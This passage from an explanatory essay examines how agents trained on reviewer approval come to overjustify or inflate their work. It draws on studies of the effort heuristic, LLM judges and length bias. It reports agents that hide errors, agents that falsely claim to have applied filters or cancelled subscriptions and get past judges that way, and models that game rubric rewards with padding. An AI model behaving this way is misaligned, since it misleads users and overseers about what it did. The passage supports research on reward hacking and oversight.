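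The sizes of the errors are more informative than the labels. In the equation behind the theorem, true return lost plus apparent return gained equals overestimation added plus underestimation removed. For the agent that skips, at a trust of 0.9, this is 2 + 2.75 = 4.5 + 0.25. About 95% of the total is added overestimation, so this agent benefits almost entirely from misleading the reviewer. For the verbose agent, at a trust of 0.1, the equation is 0.5 + 1.75 = 0 + 2.25. All of the total is removed underestimation, so this agent benefits entirely from informing the reviewer.

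For anyone measuring real agents, it seems better to keep the broad definition, report the size of both errors, and look at what the agent did before calling its behavior a display. We could narrow the definition to exclude any agent that also adds overestimation. That would rule out the agent that skips NumPy, but also one that shows off its successes and hides its failures, which surely does overjustify some of its work. The narrower definition would also still include an agent that picks mediocre work because nobody could mistake it for very bad work.

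### How suspicious should a reviewer be?

Agents display more and inflate less when the reviewer is more suspicious. Since the reviewer's belief helps determine which agent they get, they might choose the belief for its effect. The table below gives the true returns when r = 1. "Trusting" and "suspicious" refer to reviewers on either side of the thresholds.

| Task | Best policy | Agent trained by a trusting reviewer | Agent trained by a suspicious reviewer |
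|---|---|---|---|
| NumPy, succeeds half the time | Installs quietly: 3 | Skips: 1 | Installs verbosely: 2.5 |
| CUDA, succeeds half the time | Tries openly: 3.5 | Tries and hides errors: 3 | Tries openly: 3.5 |
| CUDA, succeeds a tenth of the time | Stops: 1 | Tries and hides errors: −3.4 | Tries openly: −2.5 |

Emmons described to Filan a game in which the human picks B, the rule for turning observations into beliefs, and training then produces the policy that earns the best ratings under that rule. He and his co-authors called this "strategically choosing B". If the human is too paranoid, the robot spends all its time demonstrating that it isn't destroying the house, but if the human isn't paranoid enough, the robot may learn that the human wants the house destroyed.

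Emmons was confident that some strategic choice of belief would lead to better behaviour. In the table, suspicion gives a higher true return than trust on all three tasks, as he expected, but it gives the best possible return on only one. On the other two, the reviewer's belief about silence only determines which of two failures occurs. No such belief can make training choose the best policy, because that policy leaves the same log as a worse one that looks at least as attractive.

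Filan suggested that someone who minds overjustification less than deception might want to be "a little bit paranoid". In the software examples, this is sound advice even for a reviewer who cares only about the true return. An agent that hides its errors does everything the open one does and adds concealment, so it must be worse. Training leads to verbose logging only when it appears better than skipping, and since the reviewer never underrates skipping, verbose logging must really be better in those cases.

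The case for a suspicious reviewer is weaker in the database example. A reviewer who thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent entered the database gets the detour, worth 2, when the agent could have earned 3 by finishing at once. A reviewer with no suspicion might get the full 3. But, as in Emmons's house example, this reviewer gives the same rating to an agent that finishes at once and to one that enters the database first, so training does not favour the first, worth 3, over the second, worth −18. The detour lowers the payoff by 1, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely an agent would be to enter the database if nothing in its training discouraged it.

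In practice nobody can set their suspicion separately for each task. A developer can tell raters to assume the worst about anything missing from a log, but that instruction applies to every task they rate. With a suspicion of 0.9, the same raters would train an agent to behave perfectly when CUDA usually installs without trouble and to make pointless attempts when it usually doesn't. To do better, they would need to know each task's chance of success, and if they knew that, they would depend less on the log.

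Experience would also tend to make reviewers more suspicious, although the paper doesn't explore this. Suppose a trusting reviewer trains the agent that skips NumPy, later inspects some of the machines, and finds NumPy missing in every case where the log was silent. The reviewer's trust falls below 0.3, and the next round of training produces an agent that logs verbosely.

The reviewer will now find it hard to regain trust. The new agent always leaves a verbose log after installing Python, so the reviewer can't tell from its work whether silence would still be a bad sign. Each log shows that the agent installed NumPy, but the reviewer has no evidence that it would have done so without the verbose setting. The agent also keeps printing pages that nobody wants to read.

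## Do people and automated judges reward visible effort?

An agent gains from displaying its work only if reviewers think better of the work when they see more of it. The reviewer in Lang and colleagues' simulation did so because the researchers programmed it to. The evidence about real reviewers comes from experiments on people, mostly about products and websites, and from tests of the language models that developers use as judges.

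### Liking effort and inferring quality from it

Suppose a developer watches an agent test a bug fix five times and rates that run higher than one in which the agent tested the same fix once. The developer may simply enjoy seeing diligence, or may believe, rightly or wrongly, that the extra tests make it more likely that the fix works. The rating is the same in each case, but training on it has different consequences.

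In Lang and colleagues' model, a reviewer's enjoyment of a display raises the true return. If the person who enjoys the five tests also pays for them, the agent may be wasting nothing. (A hired rater's enjoyment is another matter, because the customer who ends up with the agent may not share it.)

If reviewers instead reward visible effort because they infer quality from it, that inference changes the apparent return. The result can be overjustification if the inference corrects the developer's doubts about a good fix, but is closer to deceptive inflation if the tests prove nothing. So to know which failure a preference for visible effort would produce, we need to know why reviewers reward effort and whether the effort they see is evidence of quality.

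### Poems, paintings and armour

Justin Kruger and three colleagues proposed in 2004 that people use effort as a rule of thumb for quality, which they called the effort heuristic. In three experiments, they varied how long people were told a work had taken. In the first, people read a poem and were told that the poet had spent either 4 or 18 hours on it. Those told 18 hours rated the poem higher and thought a poetry magazine would pay more for it.

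In the second experiment, people compared two paintings by the same artist. The researchers told half of them that the first painting took 4 hours and the second 26, and told the other half the reverse. People tended to prefer whichever painting they thought had taken longer. Self-described art experts relied on the hours as much as novices did, which suggests that expert raters may not be immune to this bias.

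In the third experiment, people rated pictures of medieval arms and armour and were told that a blacksmith had spent either 15 or 110 hours on the final piece. The hours made more difference to people who saw a blurry image than to those who saw a sharp one. This suggests that people use effort to fill in what they can't see, since a simple liking for hard work shouldn't depend much on the sharpness of the picture. A reviewer who has only an agent's final report also has little direct evidence.

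The heuristic is less dependable than these results suggest. FORRT's atlas of replications, in its entry *The effort heuristic*, lists a 2023 replication by Ziano and colleagues. The painting result replicated, but the poem result failed in a first attempt, and a revised second attempt gave mixed results.

People can draw different conclusions from effort. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, led some participants to think that good art takes effort and others that it takes talent. They found that what participants inferred from effort was "highly malleable" and depended on which idea they had in mind. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *The effort heuristic in little-c evaluations*, even report an "effort-derogation effect" in judgments of everyday creative work, based on twenty drawings from a creativity test.

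It isn't obvious how people interpret an AI agent's visible effort. Someone who sees an agent run the same test eight times might think it's thorough or that it doesn't know what it's doing.

### Waiting a minute for the same flights

Kruger's participants were only told about effort, but in *The Labor Illusion* (Buell and Norton, 2011) people watched it, in a setting closer to an agent at work. Buell and Norton had 266 people search for the same trip on a simulated travel website. Some got results at once. The others waited between 10 and 60 seconds, looking either at a plain progress bar or at one with a running display of the sites being searched and the fares found. Everyone then saw the same list of flights at the same prices.

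People who saw the search in progress rated the site 5.36 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.96 among those who saw only a progress bar, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Showing the search raised ratings at every waiting time. Ratings generally fell as the wait grew longer, so people still rated the site lower for the delay.

The second experiment resembles the comparisons that developers use in training. Each of 118 people tried two travel sites, one instant and one slow, and chose between them. When the slow site showed its work, 62% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a 60-second wait. When it showed only a progress bar, the figures were 42% and 23%. The groups were small, so the evidence that people prefer the slow site to the instant one is weak, but the evidence that showing the work increased preference for the slow site is statistically strong.

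We can apply the formula from Lang and colleagues' model to these choices. With β = 1, standard training would treat the 63% as evidence that the site with the one-minute wait and the display is better than the instant site by about 0.5. It would treat the 23% as evidence that the same wait without the display is worse than the instant site by about 1.2. The display therefore adds about 1.7, which more than offsets the wait. A system trained on these choices would learn to make people wait and watch the display, even though the flights are the same.

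The experiments don't settle whether people thought the flights were better or just liked the service more, because the rating averaged four answers about the site's quality, whether people would want to use it, what they would pay and whether others would approve. Buell and Norton explain the effect partly by reciprocity. People who think a company has worked hard for them feel they should give something back, and earlier research suggests they can feel this even when the effort doesn't affect the quality of the service.

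A grateful rater may give an agent a higher score without enjoying its display or thinking better of its work. Lang and colleagues' model does not include gratitude, and a reward model trained on the ratings would score it as quality. A travel site also has no correct value to compare the ratings with, so the people who saw the search may have overrated the site, or the people who saw a progress bar may have underrated it.

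### Longer explanations and confidence in an answer

Researchers can measure both what people believe about a language model's answers and whether those beliefs are right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. These estimates measure belief in the answer, with little influence from liking or gratitude.

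Some questions were multiple-choice, on subjects from school to professional level, and the rest were trivia. The researchers chose them so that the models would be confident about some and unsure about others. The three models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o) got between 50% and 63% right. Most participants lacked the expertise to answer the multiple-choice questions on their own, so they had to rely heavily on the explanation.

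In the first experiment, participants read the models' default explanations and tended to overestimate how often the answers were right. In the second, the models wrote explanations at three lengths and with three degrees of expressed confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer even when it was no more likely to be right.

The model chose its answer before the researchers asked it to explain that answer at a length they set, so a longer explanation could not make the answer more correct. People still treated a longer explanation as evidence that the answer was correct. Training a model on their confidence would therefore reward length.

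This is the clearest evidence that people infer quality from apparent effort, though here the inference is wrong. It supports the theory's premise that showing more raises a reviewer's estimate, but it points more towards inflated results than towards overjustification. An explanation that makes people surer of a wrong answer leads them to overestimate it more. If the same explanation came with a correct answer that people doubted, it would stop them from underestimating the answer, but they would still have to spend time reading it.

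The models tested are old, and current ones make fewer mistakes on questions like these. If a model is nearly always right, the extra confidence people get from a long explanation does less harm and more often corrects unwarranted doubt. People's tendency to trust answers with longer explanations should change more slowly, at least where people can't check the answer themselves.

### What raters believe about the agent

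In the theory, the reward for a display also depends on how much the reviewer trusts the agent. For this to be true, ratings of the same behaviour must change with the reviewer's beliefs about the agent. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*.

One group watched a video of a self-driving car that obeyed the traffic laws and overtook safely, and another watched a video of a car that drifted across lanes and crashed. A control group watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving. In each pair, one clip showed faster driving that would be dangerous if done badly, and the other showed slower driving with more room for error.

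People who had seen the crashes leaned more towards the cautious clips than people who had seen the good driving. With 46 people in each group, the difference was small but statistically significant (p = 0.015). Neither group differed significantly from the control group. The researchers also analysed only the answers given with extremely high confidence.

So doubts about an agent can make raters favour behaviour that looks careful, even when nothing goes wrong in the clips. The experiment doesn't show how people interpret missing evidence, though. The raters saw everything the car did in each clip and had to consider what it might do later, whereas Lang and colleagues' reviewer has to guess what the agent has already done. None of these experiments tested how people rate a silent log.

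### Judges that take the agent's word

Developers also use language models to judge how well agents do and to choose runs for training. A judge model has no enjoyment that counts towards the true return, so any extra credit it gives for effort is an error if it doesn't match the value of the work to the user.

In *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) compared automated judges with human experts. They collected 1,302 trajectories from agents doing tasks on websites, such as shopping, posting on a forum or updating a work schedule. Six experts used the screenshots, actions and written reasoning to decide whether the agent had succeeded in each one. On a sample that two experts labelled, they agreed about success 89% of the time.

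The researchers then tested 12 judges. None reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the runs each judge marked as successful were failures according to the experts. The errors usually favoured the agents. On one set of tasks, the experts found that an agent built on the model Qwen2.5-VL succeeded 33% of the time, while a judge built on GPT-4o estimated 53%. The benchmarks' own fixed rules were mostly too strict and missed 44% of the successes the experts recognised.

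Some of the judges' errors came from believing the agent's false claims. In one run, a user asked for a search filter with a particular ID. The agent failed several times to apply it, then wrote in its reasoning that it had, and the judge agreed. In another, the user wanted the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row and wrote that it was the right one, and the judge accepted that too.

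A judge can give an agent credit for more than it did even when the agent says nothing false. A user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put the cereal in the cart and truthfully told the user that it had found it, but the judge wrongly concluded that the agent had bought it.

These are cases of overestimation, and they suggest that the judge resembles Lang and colleagues' trusting reviewer. If one sentence can convince a judge that the work succeeded, an agent has more reason to write that sentence and little reason to produce evidence that takes more work. The judges in this study were models from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates may be out of date.

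Lù and colleagues also asked the judges whether the agent had repeated itself in a loop or taken unnecessary actions that could cause side effects. The answers show how well a judge detects waste. When one judge, built on GPT-4o mini, reported such unnecessary actions, it was right only about 7% of the time. Its reports of loops were mostly right, but it found between 17% and 59% of the loops that the experts had marked, depending on what it saw of the final page.

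A judge that misses waste can make overjustification much worse. Suppose demonstrating the fix in the bug example loses 4 instead of 2, and the judge doesn't notice any of the loss. The demonstrated fix is then worth 6 but appears to the judge to be worth 10, so training rewards it more than the quiet fix, which appears to be worth 7. A developer who noticed the loss would prefer the quiet fix. The earlier limit on waste no longer applies, because the judge now overestimates the work by 4.

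### Padding an answer and padding a run

A narrower question is whether judges prefer longer runs simply because they are longer. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) tested a judge on pairs of answers in which one was worse by design. In one kind of pair, the program made the worse answer by copying the good one and repeating some of its sentences at the end, which added length but no new content.

The judge, a 7-billion-parameter model, chose the padded answer 7.5% of the time in English, 17.5% in Arabic and Swahili, and 25% in Hindi. Each figure comes from 40 judgments of 10 original answers, so 7.5% is three judgments and 25% is ten. The differences between languages could easily be due to chance.

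These numbers are mildly reassuring, since even a small model usually wasn't misled by the padding. But repeated sentences are about the easiest kind of padding to recognise. If an agent writes a dozen unnecessary tests and describes them accurately, a judge has to know something about the task to see that the tests weren't worth writing.

For agents, KC proposes a matching measure called trajectory-length bias. It takes a correct run, adds redundant steps, and counts how often the judge prefers the longer version. The paper defines the measure without giving any results for it, so *BabelJudge* is evidence about padded answers and not yet about padded runs. (Length bias in reward models, which learn from ratings, is a separate matter.)

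### Care that leaves the reply unchanged

A judge that sees only an agent's reply cannot credit anything the reply leaves out. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows how easily a developer could miss this when evaluating a judge.

The test simulates a customer-support desk. The agent is a fixed script that handles each case correctly. It verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks that the order is eligible, issues a refund or passes the case on, and then replies. A program makes faulty copies of these clean runs by changing one step, such as skipping the eligibility check or refunding the wrong amount. The final set contains 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six types of fault.

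In four of the six types, the reply to the customer stays the same. For example, if a customer is entitled to a full refund, an agent that checks this and one that doesn't both say that the money is on its way. The software allows a refund without the check, as a real payment system might, so the customer can't tell whether the agent checked.

A judge with 14 billion parameters read only the customer's request and the reply. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these four types of fault, depending on the type, and it flagged the clean originals exactly as often. In all 151 cases where Mohammadi had the judge's verdict on both the faulty run and its original, the two verdicts were the same, so the judge detected none of the faults. A developer who saw only the flag rates for faulty runs might wrongly conclude that the judge catches about half of the hidden errors.

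The judge couldn't have done otherwise, since it read the same text in both runs. It flagged some kinds of case more often than others, even when they contained no faults. It flagged 13 of 17 flawless full-price refunds, but none of 50 flawless cases of certain other kinds. The types of fault that occurred only in refund cases therefore seemed easier to detect. When Mohammadi repeated the test on a newer version of the software that runs the model, the judge flagged only 20% to 26% of the same faults, although the text was unchanged.

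The same model did far better when it saw every step and was told to check each one. It flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs. With only 100 clean runs, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%.

The judge had to see the agent's steps to catch these faults, but seeing them was not quite enough. In a further test, the model saw every step but was told to report a fault only if the reply gave a reason to. It still flagged all 100 runs in which the agent skipped the eligibility check or refunded the wrong amount. It flagged 32 of the 50 in which the agent looked up the policy for a product that didn't exist, and only 6 of the 50 in which the agent never looked up the policy at all. Seeing every step also doesn't help every judge. A smaller model with 8 billion parameters, told to check each step, flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including clean ones.

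An agent trained on the scores of a reviewer who sees only its final report therefore gets no reward for care that the report doesn't mention. Suppose a refund is worth 10 if the agent checked the customer's eligibility and 6 if it didn't, because some unchecked refunds will go to customers who weren't owed them. A reviewer who reads only the reply, and thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent checked, values both refunds at 8, so training doesn't favour the careful agent. If checking takes time and the reviewer gives slow replies lower scores, training favours the agent that skips the check.

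The careful agent can get more approval by mentioning the check. Having to read the extra sentence might reduce the value of the work by 0.1. If the reviewer believes the sentence, the run then appears to be worth 9.9 instead of 8. This is overjustification by the formal definition, though hardly anyone would object to losing 0.1. But a careless agent's run also appears to be worth 9.9 if it adds the same sentence, so approval now rewards reporting the check whether or not the agent did it.

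Mohammadi didn't test whether a true sentence of this kind would have changed the judge's verdicts, but did test false ones. In one of the other two types of fault, the program left the work intact and added an invented promise to the reply. The judge that saw every step and was told to check them flagged one of the four promises, an apology with a voucher, all 8 times it appeared. It flagged the other three only once in 42 runs.

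In one of the runs the judge missed, the agent told the customer that it had also cancelled a linked subscription, but no such subscription appeared in the run. The judge checked all six steps, found them correct and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. So a judge can verify every action and still not compare the agent's claims with those actions. Four sentences and one model are too few to say how common this is.

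Real replies carry more information than these scripted ones. Mohammadi also let a language model handle 60 cases. A rule-based checker found faults in 13, and in all of them the agent had stopped too early. The judge that saw only the reply flagged 11 of the 13, but it also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that the checker passed. The judge that checked each step flagged 6 of the 13. In the seven it missed, the agent had looked up the order, done nothing more, and written a reply that sounded as if it had resolved the case.

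A final report can therefore be good evidence of some failures, but it provides no evidence about steps that don't change what the agent writes. Much of what people mean by care, such as checking before moving money, consists of such steps.

### Are reviewers right to infer quality from effort?

Effort is probably a sign of quality in many human services. Buell and Norton note that quality often rises with the time a provider spends, as in health care or legal and financial advice. If a client can't judge a contract but knows that the lawyer spent a day on it, that is some evidence of quality, because a lawyer's time is expensive and few would waste a day of it.

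That reasoning doesn't apply well to AI agents. An agent can write another page in seconds, and the customer usually pays for it, so the extra page is weak evidence that the work is good. Visible checking could still predict quality if better agents check more. None of the studies above measured whether it does, for example by comparing how often agents tested their fixes with how many of the fixes worked.

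The available evidence gives some reason to doubt that reviewers reward visible effort. Hu and colleagues found that most of the repeated tests in coding agents' logs were signs of difficulty, so a reviewer who took them for thoroughness would mostly have rewarded agents for struggling. The judge that checked each step at the support desk seems to have treated repetition as a fault. It flagged four of the 47 live runs that the rules passed, and the agent had repeated a call in all four.

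Reviewers have much better reason to trust a visible check when it is part of doing the job. At the support desk, the procedure requires an eligibility check before a refund, and a judge that looked for this check in the log could separate good runs from bad ones perfectly. This is partly because Mohammadi's test defines leaving out the check as a fault. Still, the check gives reviewers the kind of evidence they need, because it shows whether the agent followed the procedure, although repeating it adds almost nothing.

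An agent's report can also be informative if it varies with the quality of the work. Steyvers and colleagues worded a model's explanations hesitantly when its internal confidence was low and firmly when it was high. People then estimated the accuracy of the answers more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

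## How much of length bias is overjustification?

Researchers have studied length more than any other form of visible effort in language models. Length bias is the tendency of reviewers or reward models to score longer answers higher when quality is equal. It resembles overjustification because the reader spends time on words whose main effect is a better rating. But answers can also grow without a reviewer who doubts good work, because the extra words help, a reward model exaggerates a pattern in its data, or the training formula happens to favour long text.

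### Length in reward models, then and now

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters on three sets of preferences: people's choices between answers to general questions, upvotes on answers to technical questions, and computer-generated preferences between chat replies. Training more than doubled the average length of answers to general questions, from 100 tokens (words or parts of words) to 230. The researchers then compared answers of similar length from before and after training, to see how much the reward had risen for reasons other than length. Only 2% of the gain remained for general questions, compared with 27% for chat replies and 53% for technical questions.

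They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. Language models standing in for human judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56% of the time on general questions, compared with 58% for ordinary preference training. On chat replies, the rates were 64% for the length formula and 63% for ordinary training.

A preference for length among the judges can explain at most part of this. When the researchers took the longest of eight answers from the original model, those answers averaged 141 tokens, and the judges preferred them only 48% of the time. Answers from the model trained on length were shorter, at 118 tokens, and did better. Singhal and colleagues suspect that a penalty for straying too far from the original model's writing ruled out repetitive filler, so the model had to add description instead. Without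 that penalty, answers grew to 167 tokens and the judges liked them less.

In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) scored 4,000 answers with an ordinary reward model and found that scores rose strongly with length. They treated length as a confounder that can influence the ratings and also correlate with real quality, so a reward model may learn to reward length instead of quality.

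The effect of length is weaker in newer reward models. *PIKA* (2025), a project on synthetic training data, found a correlation of 0.31 between length and reward across 5,000 prompts with five answers each. The longest answer got the highest reward 30.8% of the time, compared with an expected 20% if length made no difference.

In some reward models the bias has reversed. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a correct answer of about 170 words, a wrong answer of about 180, and a wordier version of the correct answer of about 480. A model with no length bias should choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is short or wordy. The oldest of the five chose the correct answer more often when it was wordy. Several newer models chose it less often, so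 padding could make them prefer a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

Scores from one of these newer models still rose with length across a broad collection of answers, with a rank correlation of 0.27, compared with 0.61 for the oldest model. But the collection mixes answers to different questions, some of which need longer answers. When Fein and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt, the correlation averaged only 0.10 in absolute value across the five models.

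Researchers still think length bias is worth testing for. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a new benchmark, built from real users' choices, that covers cases where people did not prefer the longer or more heavily formatted answer.

### When padding counts as overjustification

An invented example shows what we would need to measure. Suppose a correct answer is worth 10 to a reader and a wrong one 0. The reader can't check the answer, and thinks a short version has a 60% chance of being correct, so it appears to be worth 6. Padding raises the reader's estimate to 85%, but the extra reading time subtracts 1 whether or not the answer is correct, so the padded version appears to be worth 8.5 − 1 = 7.5.

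| Answer | True value | Apparent value | Overestimation error | Underestimation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 10 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Correct, padded | 9 | 7.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Wrong, short | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Wrong, padded | −1 | 7.5 | 8.5 | 0 |

Padding a correct answer is overjustification. It reduces the reader's underestimate from 4 to 1.5, but also lowers the answer's true value from 10 to 9. The same padding on a wrong answer is inflation, because it raises both the reader's overestimate and the answer's apparent value. The text may look equally padded in both cases, so nobody can classify the padding without knowing whether the answer is right.

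A model that pads every answer corrects unwarranted doubt about its good answers and inflates its bad ones. Suppose it answers 80% of questions correctly, and padding lowers the true value of every answer by 1 and raises its apparent value by 1.5. Padding then shifts the reader's error by 2.5 per answer, which removes underestimation of the correct answers and adds overestimation of the wrong ones. So 80% of the total shift corrects unwarranted doubt and 20% inflates bad answers. As long as padding raises the reader's confidence equally in right and wrong answers, the share that corrects unwarranted doubt equals the model's accuracy.

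In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, the models answered 50% to 63% of the questions correctly. If longer explanations raised people's confidence equally in right and wrong answers, only about half to three fifths of that increase corrected unwarranted doubt.

Padding a correct answer is overjustification only if the extra words take more effort to read than they are worth. Fein and colleagues held correctness fixed, as a test of length bias should, but they didn't measure how much effort a reader would spend on the extra 300 words. Such a test can show that a reward model responds to length when correctness is equal, but it can't show that the extra length leaves anyone worse off.

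### Rubrics that reward what an answer contains

Many newer systems learn from a rubric reward, a training score that a judge model computes by checking an answer against a list of weighted criteria. A medical rubric might give credit for naming at least three symptoms and for advising the reader to see a doctor. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed evidence that answers can become much longer and worse during training on such a score.

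They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions. Each question had its own rubric of weighted criteria. During training, a judge model marked each criterion as met or unmet, and the answer's score was the share of the total weight it earned. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) evaluated the results but took no part in training.

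This design separates the judge's mistakes from faults in the rubric. With the weak judge, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited criteria early in medical training and 65% by the end. With the strong judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The judges often gave full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, or for a claim that the answer only implied.

Even with the strong judge, answers got worse in ways the rubric missed. The panel compared the original medical model with the trained one on 500 questions, first with the rubrics and then without them. With the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without them, it preferred the original on 78.4%. It also rated both models from 1 to 7 without using the rubrics:

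| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that length bias comes from the content of the rubrics. They classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight was on things an answer must contain, such as facts, disclaimers and formatting. Only 8.6% was on avoiding errors or unwanted material. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The share of criteria about what to include that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its success rate at avoiding errors and unwanted material fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

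For any given question, the model met more of the first kind of criterion, about what to include, at the points in training when its answer was longer (a correlation of 0.53). Length had no relation to the second kind. As the model met more of the first kind, it also made more claims and more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false hardly changed. The rating for factual correctness fell, but the panel's instructions tied it to the number of errors, so an answer almost three times as long would score lower even if the same proportion of its claims were false.

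The evidence is correlational. Length, claims and rubric scores changed together during training, and the researchers didn't train a model on rubrics with different weights to see whether its answers stayed short. They also ran each configuration only once, so they can't tell how much the results would vary between runs. The panel's preference for the original model is partly due to the panel's instructions to mark down padding and to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter accurate answer.

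Mahmoud and colleagues found a milder version of the pattern on HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions with rubrics written by doctors. The trained model's answers were 1.7 times as long as the original's, and overall quality fell by only 0.24. The researchers link the smaller effects to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics. Those rubrics can't explain why the answers grew less, because the model never trained on them. The questions themselves are a more likely reason.

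A badly specified rubric is also a different problem from a reviewer who can't see the work. In Lang and colleagues' theory, the reviewer values the right things but has incomplete evidence. Mahmoud and colleagues' judge sees the entire answer, but its rubric rewards the wrong things. It gives short answers low scores for leaving things out, whether or not the reader needed them. Changing the criteria would change the score, but giving the judge more evidence about how the model produced the answer wouldn't.

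We could still treat the rubric score as the apparent return and the panel's overall rating as the true return. The trained model then has a higher apparent return but a lower true return, so by Lang and colleagues' general result it must show overjustification, deceptive inflation or both. We would need the two scores on the same scale to measure how much of each it shows, and we have no way to convert a share of rubric points into a rating out of 7.

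Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, use "verbosity exploitation" to mean long answers with little substance that a model writes to satisfy a demand for completeness. They class their account of such behaviour as a synthesis of the literature, not an established finding, and the explanation based on rubric weights seems to warrant the same level of confidence.

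### Longer answers that are better

Some of the preference for length is deserved. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how Starling Beta, a 2024 model, rose ten places in a public ranking based on users' votes after preference training. Its answers got longer, but in Lambert's judgement the extra length helped the people rating them. Lambert adds that longer answers can seem more thorough or trustworthy to people who judge them quickly. Those raters may be rewarding answers for reassuring them, and the extra length could then be overjustification or inflation, depending on whether the answer is right.

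Shorter replies can also give worse advice. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) analysed 14,375 replies from eight models to Reddit users who had described a personal conflict and been judged at fault by other users. Replies that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. A reviewer who always preferred the shorter reply would therefore tend to reward flattery in this setting.

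In a separate experiment, when Lamparth and colleagues penalised length during training, answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens and accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. The lost words may have helped the model reach the right answer, but the penalty also made it express more confidence, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show that the words were useful.

### Reward models that exaggerate

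A reward model can favour length more strongly than the people whose choices it learned from. In Singhal and colleagues' data on general questions, people preferred the longer answer 55.7% of the time. The scores from the reward model trained on those choices had a correlation of 0.72 with length. If scores and lengths are roughly normally distributed, the model scored the longer of two answers higher about 76% of the time.

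Part of that gap would appear even with a perfect reward model. If people slightly prefer longer answers but choose with a lot of random error, they may pick the longer one only 56% of the time. A perfect reward model would learn the slight preference without the error, so it would always give the longer of two otherwise identical answers a higher score.

The model's mistakes are better evidence of exaggeration. When it confidently predicted the wrong choice, that choice was nearly always the longer answer. Singhal and colleagues also removed examples until length gave answers no advantage in the data. On general questions, the correlation with length disappeared, but the new reward model predicted people's choices only 52.6% of the time, down from 61.5% and barely better than chance. The first model had apparently learned mostly to predict choices from length.

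On technical questions, the same change produced answers that the judges preferred to those from ordinary training 57% of the time. These answers averaged 148 tokens, down from the model's initial 203. The extra length from ordinary training doesn't seem to have helped anyone here, including reviewers. A reward model's errors can make answers longer than reviewers would choose, and overjustification can't explain that part of the growth.

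### Length from the training formula

Answers can get longer during training even when no reviewer is involved. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training models to reason. The model writes several answers to the same question, and training makes the above-average ones more likely and the rest less likely. For mathematics, a simple rule can determine which answers are correct.

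The formula divides each answer's reward or penalty by the answer's length. If a wrong answer gets a penalty of 1, each token receives 0.01 of it in a 100-token answer but only 0.0025 in a 400-token answer, so training discourages each token of the longer answer a quarter as strongly. When an answer is correct, each token receives more of the reward if the answer is short. The model therefore learns to write shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones.

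This can't be overjustification, because the rule marks every correct answer as correct, which leaves no doubt for padding to reduce. When Liu and colleagues removed the division by length and a second adjustment, wrong answers stopped getting steadily longer and the model reasoned about as well as before. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports their explanation. It tested a simpler training method, which produced longer answers when it used both correct and incorrect examples than when it used only correct ones.

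The size and direction of length bias's effect on training depend on the method. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the effect in GRPO as "not very significant", because rewards and penalties roughly balance within each step. In GSPO, a related method, correct answers dominate and the model's answers tend to get shorter.

Mahmoud and colleagues also trained with GRPO, so its formula may have lengthened their model's answers. But the formula can't account for all of the growth. Their medical runs differed only in the judge, and answers became 4.1 times as long with the weak judge but 2.8 times as long with the strong one, so the reward must have caused at least that difference.

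The formula may have contributed to the 2023 results too. Liu and colleagues examined several popular open implementations of PPO, the training method that Singhal and colleagues used, and found that all of them divided by length. But when Singhal and colleagues changed only the preference data, their model's answers to technical questions became shorter, so in that case the data mattered more.

### Padding when the model is unsure

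A model may also write more when it is uncertain, for example by covering several possible answers. *R²PO* (2026) reports that on 100 school mathematics problems, a baseline model's wrong answers averaged 281 tokens and its right answers 212. This fits the idea, but hard problems take more steps to solve and also cause more mistakes, so the same gap could appear without any padding.

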